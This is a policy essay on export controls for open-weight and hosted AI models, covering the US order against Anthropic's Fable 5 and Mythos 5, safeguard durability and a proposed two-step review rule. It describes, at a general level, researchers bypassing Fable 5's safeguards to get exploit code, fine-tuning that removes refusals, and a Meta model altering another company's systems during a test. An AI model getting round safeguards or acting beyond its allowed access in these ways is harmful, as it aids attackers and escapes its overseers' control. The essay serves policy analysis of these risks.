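The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed in hacking. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had suggested that rising costs and secrecy might make open-weight models fall further behind. Open-weight models have also become much more capable, as Kimi K3's success in a simulated network attack showed.

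Because capable models are already online, releasing another of the same strength adds less risk than it would have in 2024. But releasing a model that matched the best closed models would now make available a more dangerous ability than any developer could have released in 2024.

Evidence of real misuse has also grown. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs originally designed for security testers that let an AI model carry out an attack. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to the spread of such frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The most prominent framework,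 Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the AI agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Open models can still add risk without letting attackers do anything new, because the frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. If attackers can try ten times as many targets for the same money, expected harm rises.

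However, the NCSC's account doesn't establish how much of the rise is due to open weights, because it mentions open models and illegal resellers together without giving the share of attacks that used each. If open models disappeared, some attackers would presumably buy more access from resellers. Resellers would be a less reliable source, since a hosting company can detect them and close their accounts. In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC said capable open-source models would probably make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence. The recent attacks are at least consistent with that forecast.

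### How small increases add up

Assessing marginal risk one release at a time also allows small increases to compound. If a regulator permits any release that raises expected harm by no more than 5% above its current level, ten releases at that limit would raise it by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

| Releases so far | Expected harm (100 at the start) | Increase from the latest release | Total increase |
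|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 265 | 5% | 165% |

Every release passes the test, although the regulator might never have agreed to a 63% increase proposed all at once. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and withdrawing the weights can't undo the release. Better defences can still bring the level down. The exemption in 4E091 for closed models weaker than the best published one had a similar moving baseline.

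The regulator could instead measure every release against a fixed starting date. If it allowed a total increase of 25%, the first four releases would pass because together they add about 22%, but the fifth would fail because it would bring the total to about 28%.

But a fixed baseline can lead to pointless refusals. If foreign companies made the first four releases, the regulator would have to refuse a domestic company whose model adds no more than theirs did, even though a foreign company might publish a similar model a month later. A regulator therefore needs both figures. The increase from one release helps it decide whether refusing that release would achieve anything. The total increase helps it decide how much to spend on defences and whether to seek an agreement with other countries. The total can also show that a series of individually reasonable decisions has gone too far.

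### The case against controlling weights alone

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so the United States can't remove those models from the market by controlling its own. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that American restrictions help Chinese developers. They point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and advertised it as a model that customers could use across borders. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models made up less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

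The timing of GLM-5.2 is weak evidence that controls create foreign models, since a leading model takes a long time to train. It is better evidence that controls on American models give their competitors a selling point. The OpenRouter figures measure ordinary customers' choices, and price may explain much of the shift, but they show that many customers are willing to switch. A Just Security article on technological competition accepts that export controls may gain time but expresses doubt that they can determine who leads in AI.

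According to SiliconANGLE, the US Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would effectively have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. But a criminal in another country could still download the weights, so the restriction would mainly affect law-abiding Americans. Just Security, in arguing against controls on open models, noted a similar gap in export controls on American models, which do little about misuse inside the United States.

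Restriction may also push people towards models with less supervision. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues this in *The Open Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper with almost the same title as the LessWrong critique of 4E091. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI models need. Most countries can't train a leading model, so downloading one is among their few ways to use AI without depending on a foreign host. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled hardware, unofficial tools and providers outside Western regulation.

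The paper supports this with evidence that people evade other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of controlled AI chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that staff at their organisations used prohibited public AI tools. Neither finding is about people replacing one open-weight model with another. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine is already unsupervised, so restricting that model can't move them out of supervised use. The argument works better against restrictions on closed models, such as the order to Anthropic, because those can drive customers from a service that monitors misuse to an unmonitored download.

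Gomes would put controls in the chips instead, for example by making them keep a verifiable record of large training runs. These controls could apply to any model run on those chips, wherever it came from. But Gomes accepts that chips without these features would remain in use for years, and some attackers need only a laptop.

Defenders also benefit from open weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face, for example, needed a Chinese open-weight model after its break-in, when American closed models refused to help. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* notes that those closed models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Giving verified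 defenders better access to closed models might have solved that problem without releasing any weights, but Hugging Face had little time to apply for access during the attack.

Open release may not help defenders more than attackers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Chismon also considers ideas for autonomous defence too immature to rely on. His judgement is about the short term and AI in general, but it is a reason not to assume that equal access benefits both sides equally.

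ICLE wants governments to abandon export controls that fail, help defensive tools spread, and rely more on the companies that provide access to models, which are often best placed to detect abuse. Relying on these companies works only when people use a model through a host.

These objections are much stronger against a general ban than against reviewing the most capable models before their first release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Khawam thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

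### China's draft controls

China may join the United States in restricting model exports. On 16 October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

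China's draft therefore seems to exempt only weights that are already online. A company that wanted to publish a restricted model for the first time would apparently still need a licence. This is more sensible than the American published exclusion because it gives up control only where control is already futile. The American rule lets a developer remove weights from control by posting them.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* considers how the draft could affect countries that want control over their own AI. If China held back its most capable models, these countries would have fewer alternatives to American companies. Holding them back would also weaken the claim that American restrictions are useless because a Chinese company will publish an equivalent.

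It is too early to count on this. China's commerce ministry has said that most AI technology will stay freely exportable, and preventing misuse is only one of its stated aims, so the final rules may do more to protect Chinese companies' technology than to limit the spread of dangerous abilities. For now, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). China has experience reviewing models before release, however. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that companies must pass a security assessment before offering an AI service to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025.

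### What a finding of availability can establish

Controlling a model's weights can be futile if a comparable model is already widely available. To establish this, a regulator would need to identify the alternative and compare the two models on the specific dangerous ability, after testers had removed the safeguards from both. Similar scores on a general index would not be enough. The alternative would also have to be about as cheap and easy to use, and come from a source the regulator couldn't restrict. The old American test for foreign availability required a similar comparison.

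Suppose an American company wants to publish a model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 and no cheaper to run. Refusing permission would do little to stop criminals, who can already download GLM-5.3, and would deprive American defenders of a domestic alternative. The regulator would have good reason to allow the release, but it should not record the model as safe, because both models can build working exploits. The regulator should also limit this reasoning to hacking. If the new model were much better than GLM-5.3 at helping people produce a biological virus, GLM-5.3's availability would be no reason to release it.

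If controlling a model would be futile, that is also a reason to put effort into other measures. The NCSC says that standard security practice would prevent nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. A government that can't stop criminals from getting a hacking model can still get hospitals and water companies to fix the weaknesses the model would exploit. But it would see no reason to pay for that work if it assumed the model was harmless because it was widely available.

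## When should safeguards still count in a decision about a model?

In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The government reportedly issued the order because someone had found a way past the safeguards on Fable 5. It lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic could do this only because it hosted both models itself.

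### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme, according to Fortune (2026).

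On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for exports it could otherwise make freely. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It covered every foreign national anywhere, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

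The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later wrote that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit.

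Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases of leading models. Anthropic later found in tests that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

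Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government published no evidence of its own. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The decision also had little outside scrutiny. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

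The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the rest of the order. By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

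Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as reported in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a public statement in which he attributed the requirement's withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", meaning the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Anthropic reported no reduction in the underlying model's abilities, so the government apparently changed its decision because of the safeguards and the promises.

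### What a host can repair

A company that hosts a model can fix a safeguard for every user at once. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 handles it. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and it sets the classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless. This creates a safety margin, so a minor bypass may unlock only harmless tasks.

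None of this works for a downloaded model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because the developer can't make anyone switch to a repaired version.

Anthropic has proposed four criteria for judging how serious a bypass is:

- **Capability gain:** how much it adds to what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
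- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can get hold of it.

Anthropic designed four scores for jailbreaks of hosted models: capability gain, breadth, ease of finding and ease of use. They can also be applied to models whose weights are public. Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals at once, so the breadth is high. Once somebody shares the altered copy, other people can find it easily and need no skill to get past its refusals. Three of the four scores are therefore near their maximum for almost any open-weight model, and the seriousness of the bypass depends mainly on the capability gain.

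The difference in exposure can be large. Suppose users find a serious bypass of a hosted model three times a year, and the host takes five days to notice and repair each one. The model is exposed for 15 days a year. If somebody instead strips the refusals from a downloadable model ten days after its release, it is exposed for the other 355 days of the first year and for every day after that. (These figures are illustrative, and 15 days may still be too many for a model that can do great damage in an afternoon.)

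The government's legal power over hosted models is less certain than its power over private transfers of weights. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release of the model's technology, since BIS decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown says BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not already have that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

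According to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving a foreign national the weights themselves would probably count as releasing technology. But if the developer posts the weights for everyone, the exclusion for published material applies. American export law therefore applies most clearly to private transfers of weights, and probably can't control the public downloads that nobody can repair.

### The review that left out open weights

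An executive order of 2 June directed American officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. Officials showed the framework to companies on 4 August, but it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework provides for a 30-day review of closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and that the tests may be classified.

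One explanation for the exclusion is that a voluntary system depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an adviser who says the system was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen. Still, the British and American testing agencies examined Kimi K3 shortly before its release. The explanation also doesn't cover American open-weight developers such as Reflection. Mark MacCarthy, in Tech Policy Press, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. The exclusion may not last, since Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

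MacCarthy uses two Meta models to show how odd it is to exclude open models from review. A configuration mistake let Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. The framework would exempt the successor from review because anyone could download it, although releasing the weights would make any dangerous ability harder to contain.

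Opponents of reviewing open weights often argue that it would be pointless because, even if a model passes its tests with its guardrails in place, criminals will use a version without them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safety features of closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their answers. This reply is weak, because a host can refuse to offer fine-tuning and can cut off customers who seem to be copying its model. MacCarthy argues more persuasively that the risk of safeguards failing is no reason to leave them out.

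Testers can remove a model's guardrails before they test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They then measure the version that a criminal would use, so the result still holds if someone removes the guardrails after release. The objection that guardrails can be removed is sound only against a review that measures refusals.

MacCarthy supports the objection with an example that is itself a simple test of this kind. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. A reviewer could ask such questions before release and have experts judge whether the answers would really help an attacker.

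Review before release matters more for open weights than for closed models, because a developer can still turn off a closed model after releasing it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after three days.

### Built-in limits on other goods

Other entries on the dual-use list, besides those for encryption, also have conditions on user changes. Some of the clearest are for thermal cameras, which form images from heat and are useful to both drivers and soldiers. The UK government's current list exempts several kinds of camera from control because of limits built into them.

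For instance, a thermal camera that helps the driver of an ordinary car can be exempt if it works only in that car or at an authorised test facility, and if it contains an "active mechanism" that stops it working when someone removes it from the car. Another exemption requires low resolution, a fixed lens and, in one version, a design that the user can't modify. Each detector element must cover an angle of at least 2 milliradians. At 500 metres, that is a patch 1 metre wide, so a person would be little more than a dot.

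| Item | Built-in limit | What happens if someone tampers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera for a car | Works only in the intended car | It stops working |
| Infrared camera with reduced sensitivity | A mechanism limits its response to infrared light | It stops working if someone removes the mechanism |
| Thermal camera with a low frame rate | No more than 9 images a second | It may become a faster camera |
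| Deactivated firearm | Cannot fire | A set standard is meant to make restoring it impossible |
| Open-weight model with refusal training | Declines harmful requests | It keeps its abilities and stops declining |

The first two conditions are workable mainly because tampering leaves the user with a less useful item. A thief who pulls the camera out of a car gets a camera that doesn't work. Someone who defeats the mechanism has only one working camera and must start again on the next, whereas one altered model can be copied for everyone. Officials can also check the limit fairly easily. For example, a deactivated firearm must meet a technical specification and carry a mark, so a customs officer doesn't have to test whether it could fire.

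The frame-rate limit is closer to refusal training, because the camera may be capable of more than it is set to do. The list doesn't require any protection against changing the rate, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security, in a rule on thermal cameras, required a licence for software that increases a camera's frame rate. American rules can also require a licence for the slow cameras themselves if the exporter knows they are going to a military user, according to the eCFR.

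Neither of these additions would work well for open weights. Controlling the software that removes refusals would mean controlling ordinary fine-tuning tools, and a developer who posts weights publicly doesn't know which downloads are going to an army.

An AI equivalent of the car camera would be a model that becomes useless when someone tries to alter it. Researchers have not managed this for weights that users hold in full. It is more realistic for a model inside a device, where a chip could erase its copy of the weights when someone opens the case. Engineers could test that mechanism on a few samples.

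### A two-step rule

A regulator could take account of safeguards without making them the basis of control:

1. **Does the model need protection?** Testers switch off or remove its safeguards and measure what it can do. If it stays below the danger threshold by a sufficient margin, it needs no licence, however easily users can alter it.
2. **Will the protection last?** If the model is above the threshold, the regulator credits each safeguard only for as long as it would probably work under the proposed form of release.

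The second step requires a target for how long safeguards should last. For hacking, they might have to last until defenders have fixed the weaknesses that the model can find, or until an equal model is available from a source outside the regulator's control. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so safeguards that last half a year could preserve most of the defenders' head start. A model that helped people make a biological weapon might need protection for much longer, because human vulnerability to disease is much harder to fix than software.

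| Safeguard | Hosted model | Sealed device | Open download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Some credit, because the host can retrain the model | Credit until a working jailbreak spreads, unless the maker can send updates | Almost none |
| Filters and monitoring | Credit while the host maintains them | Filters count while the seal holds, but an offline device has no monitoring | None |
| Vetting of users | Credit while only approved users have access | Covers the first buyer, but not someone who buys the device second-hand | None |
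| Hazardous data left out of training | Counted in the first step | Counted in the first step | Counted in the first step, after testers have tried to restore the knowledge |

Regulators should account for the omission of hazardous training data in the first step because it affects what the model can do. If they also credited it as a safeguard in the second step, they would count the same protection twice.

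Fable 5, the hosted model, would clearly need protection under the first step. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In the second step, the regulator would credit Fable 5's classifiers and monitoring for as long as Anthropic kept them working. The bypass would reduce that credit, depending on which abilities it exposed. If it exposed only abilities that weaker models already had, as Anthropic maintains, an order to fix it by a deadline would probably have been enough. A bypass that exposed the model's full hacking ability would be a good reason to suspend access at once.

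How much a hosted model's safeguards should count also depends on how the host behaves. If Anthropic was slow to take Amazon's report seriously, the government had a reason to trust Anthropic's safeguards less, even if this particular bypass was minor. The promises in the June 30 letter are sensible conditions for the same reason. The safeguards should stop counting if someone steals the model's weights, so the regulator would also have to check the company's security.

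Mythos 5 could pass the second step with fewer safeguards because Anthropic and the government know who uses it. This is roughly what happened on 26 June.

For a robot with a capable model sealed in its chip, the regulator would have independent engineers try to extract the weights. If they expected the seal to last two years, the regulator would count it as a safeguard for two years, unless an owner posted the weights sooner. The regulator should assess the robot's refusals separately, because a jailbreak can work without breaking the seal. The robot's safeguards should count nearly as much as a hosted model's if it regularly downloads new ones and stops working when it can't, but much less if it never goes online.

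For an open download, refusal training might get a few days of credit, and the developer's filters and monitoring would get none. The second step would therefore hardly ever change the result, so the decision would depend on the first. If the model is below the threshold, the developer can post it. If it is well above, no safeguard in the weights is currently good enough to justify posting it, although the developer could offer hosted access instead. Refusals still discourage casual misuse, so a regulator might expect developers to include them without counting them towards approval.

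Critics could fairly object that this favours companies that sell hosted access. Two companies with equally capable models could get different decisions because only one of them wants to publish its weights. This would disadvantage some legitimate users as well as developers. But only the host can correct a mistake, and the difference in treatment would apply only to models above the threshold.

It is also hard to predict how long a safeguard will last. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, government agencies and outside organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Within three days of the release, the government had a report of a narrower one. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal one eventually. A regulator can revise its estimate after each failure if the model is hosted,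 but with open weights a generous estimate could be a permanent mistake, so the regulator should not count an unproven safeguard.

The rule would work better if developers knew the threshold in advance. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category of the American list. Every company would then know which models need a licence. Companies can't learn this from the letter to Anthropic or the unpublished framework.

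### Controlling users, hosts or computing power instead

Export controls can also target the people who use models, the companies that host them or the chips that run them, rather than the model's safeguards or capabilities. These are the main candidates for what Khawam calls "chokepoints", places that many people have to pass through and a few organisations control. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

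A government can forbid exports to named companies or to types of buyer, such as foreign intelligence services. The US Entity List, which the Trump administration considered using against Chinese AI labs, works this way. Controls on users don't require the government to judge each model, and they suit hosted services and private sales, where the supplier can identify the customer. They are nearly useless for weights that anyone can download. Just Security expects attempts to keep public information from particular actors to be porous.

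Even for a hosted model, a rule about users can be hard to apply. The power that Commerce cited against Anthropic was designed for military-intelligence users in certain countries, but Commerce's letter applied it to all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so its American customers lost access too.

**Hosting.** MacCarthy wants governments to ban open-weight models that fail a safety review, and argues that the ban could cover sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. People could still share the weights, but most businesses would not use them. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that an American ban would stop only legitimate users. Who is right probably depends on the model's size. A very large model needs servers that most people have to rent, so a cloud company could refuse to run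 it, but a model that fits on a laptop needs no host after the download.

MacCarthy accepts that the ban would be hard to enforce against hosts outside American jurisdiction, and thinks the United States should respond by cooperating with China on narrow risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two governments planned to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026. MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more influence in those talks if every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, had to follow American safety rules to enter the American market.

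Limits on advanced chips make it harder to train large models and to run them at scale. They can affect a foreign developer that would never submit a model for review, but they also restrict its harmless models. An August 2026 Just Security article questions whether the chokepoints that American technology policy has relied on for most of a decade are still a useful guide. More efficient training is one reason to doubt that they are.

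Controls on hosting still require a judgement about capability, because a government that tells cloud companies to refuse dangerous models has to tell them which models are dangerous. Chip limits don't require that judgement, but only because they treat all large models alike.

The best time to control a new open-weight model is just before its developer posts the weights, when only one organisation has them and a regulator can still ask for tests or a different form of release. An American regulator can't require this of a company in China, and once that company has posted its model, only controls on hosting and computing power can still have much effect. These controls work better on large models than on small ones.
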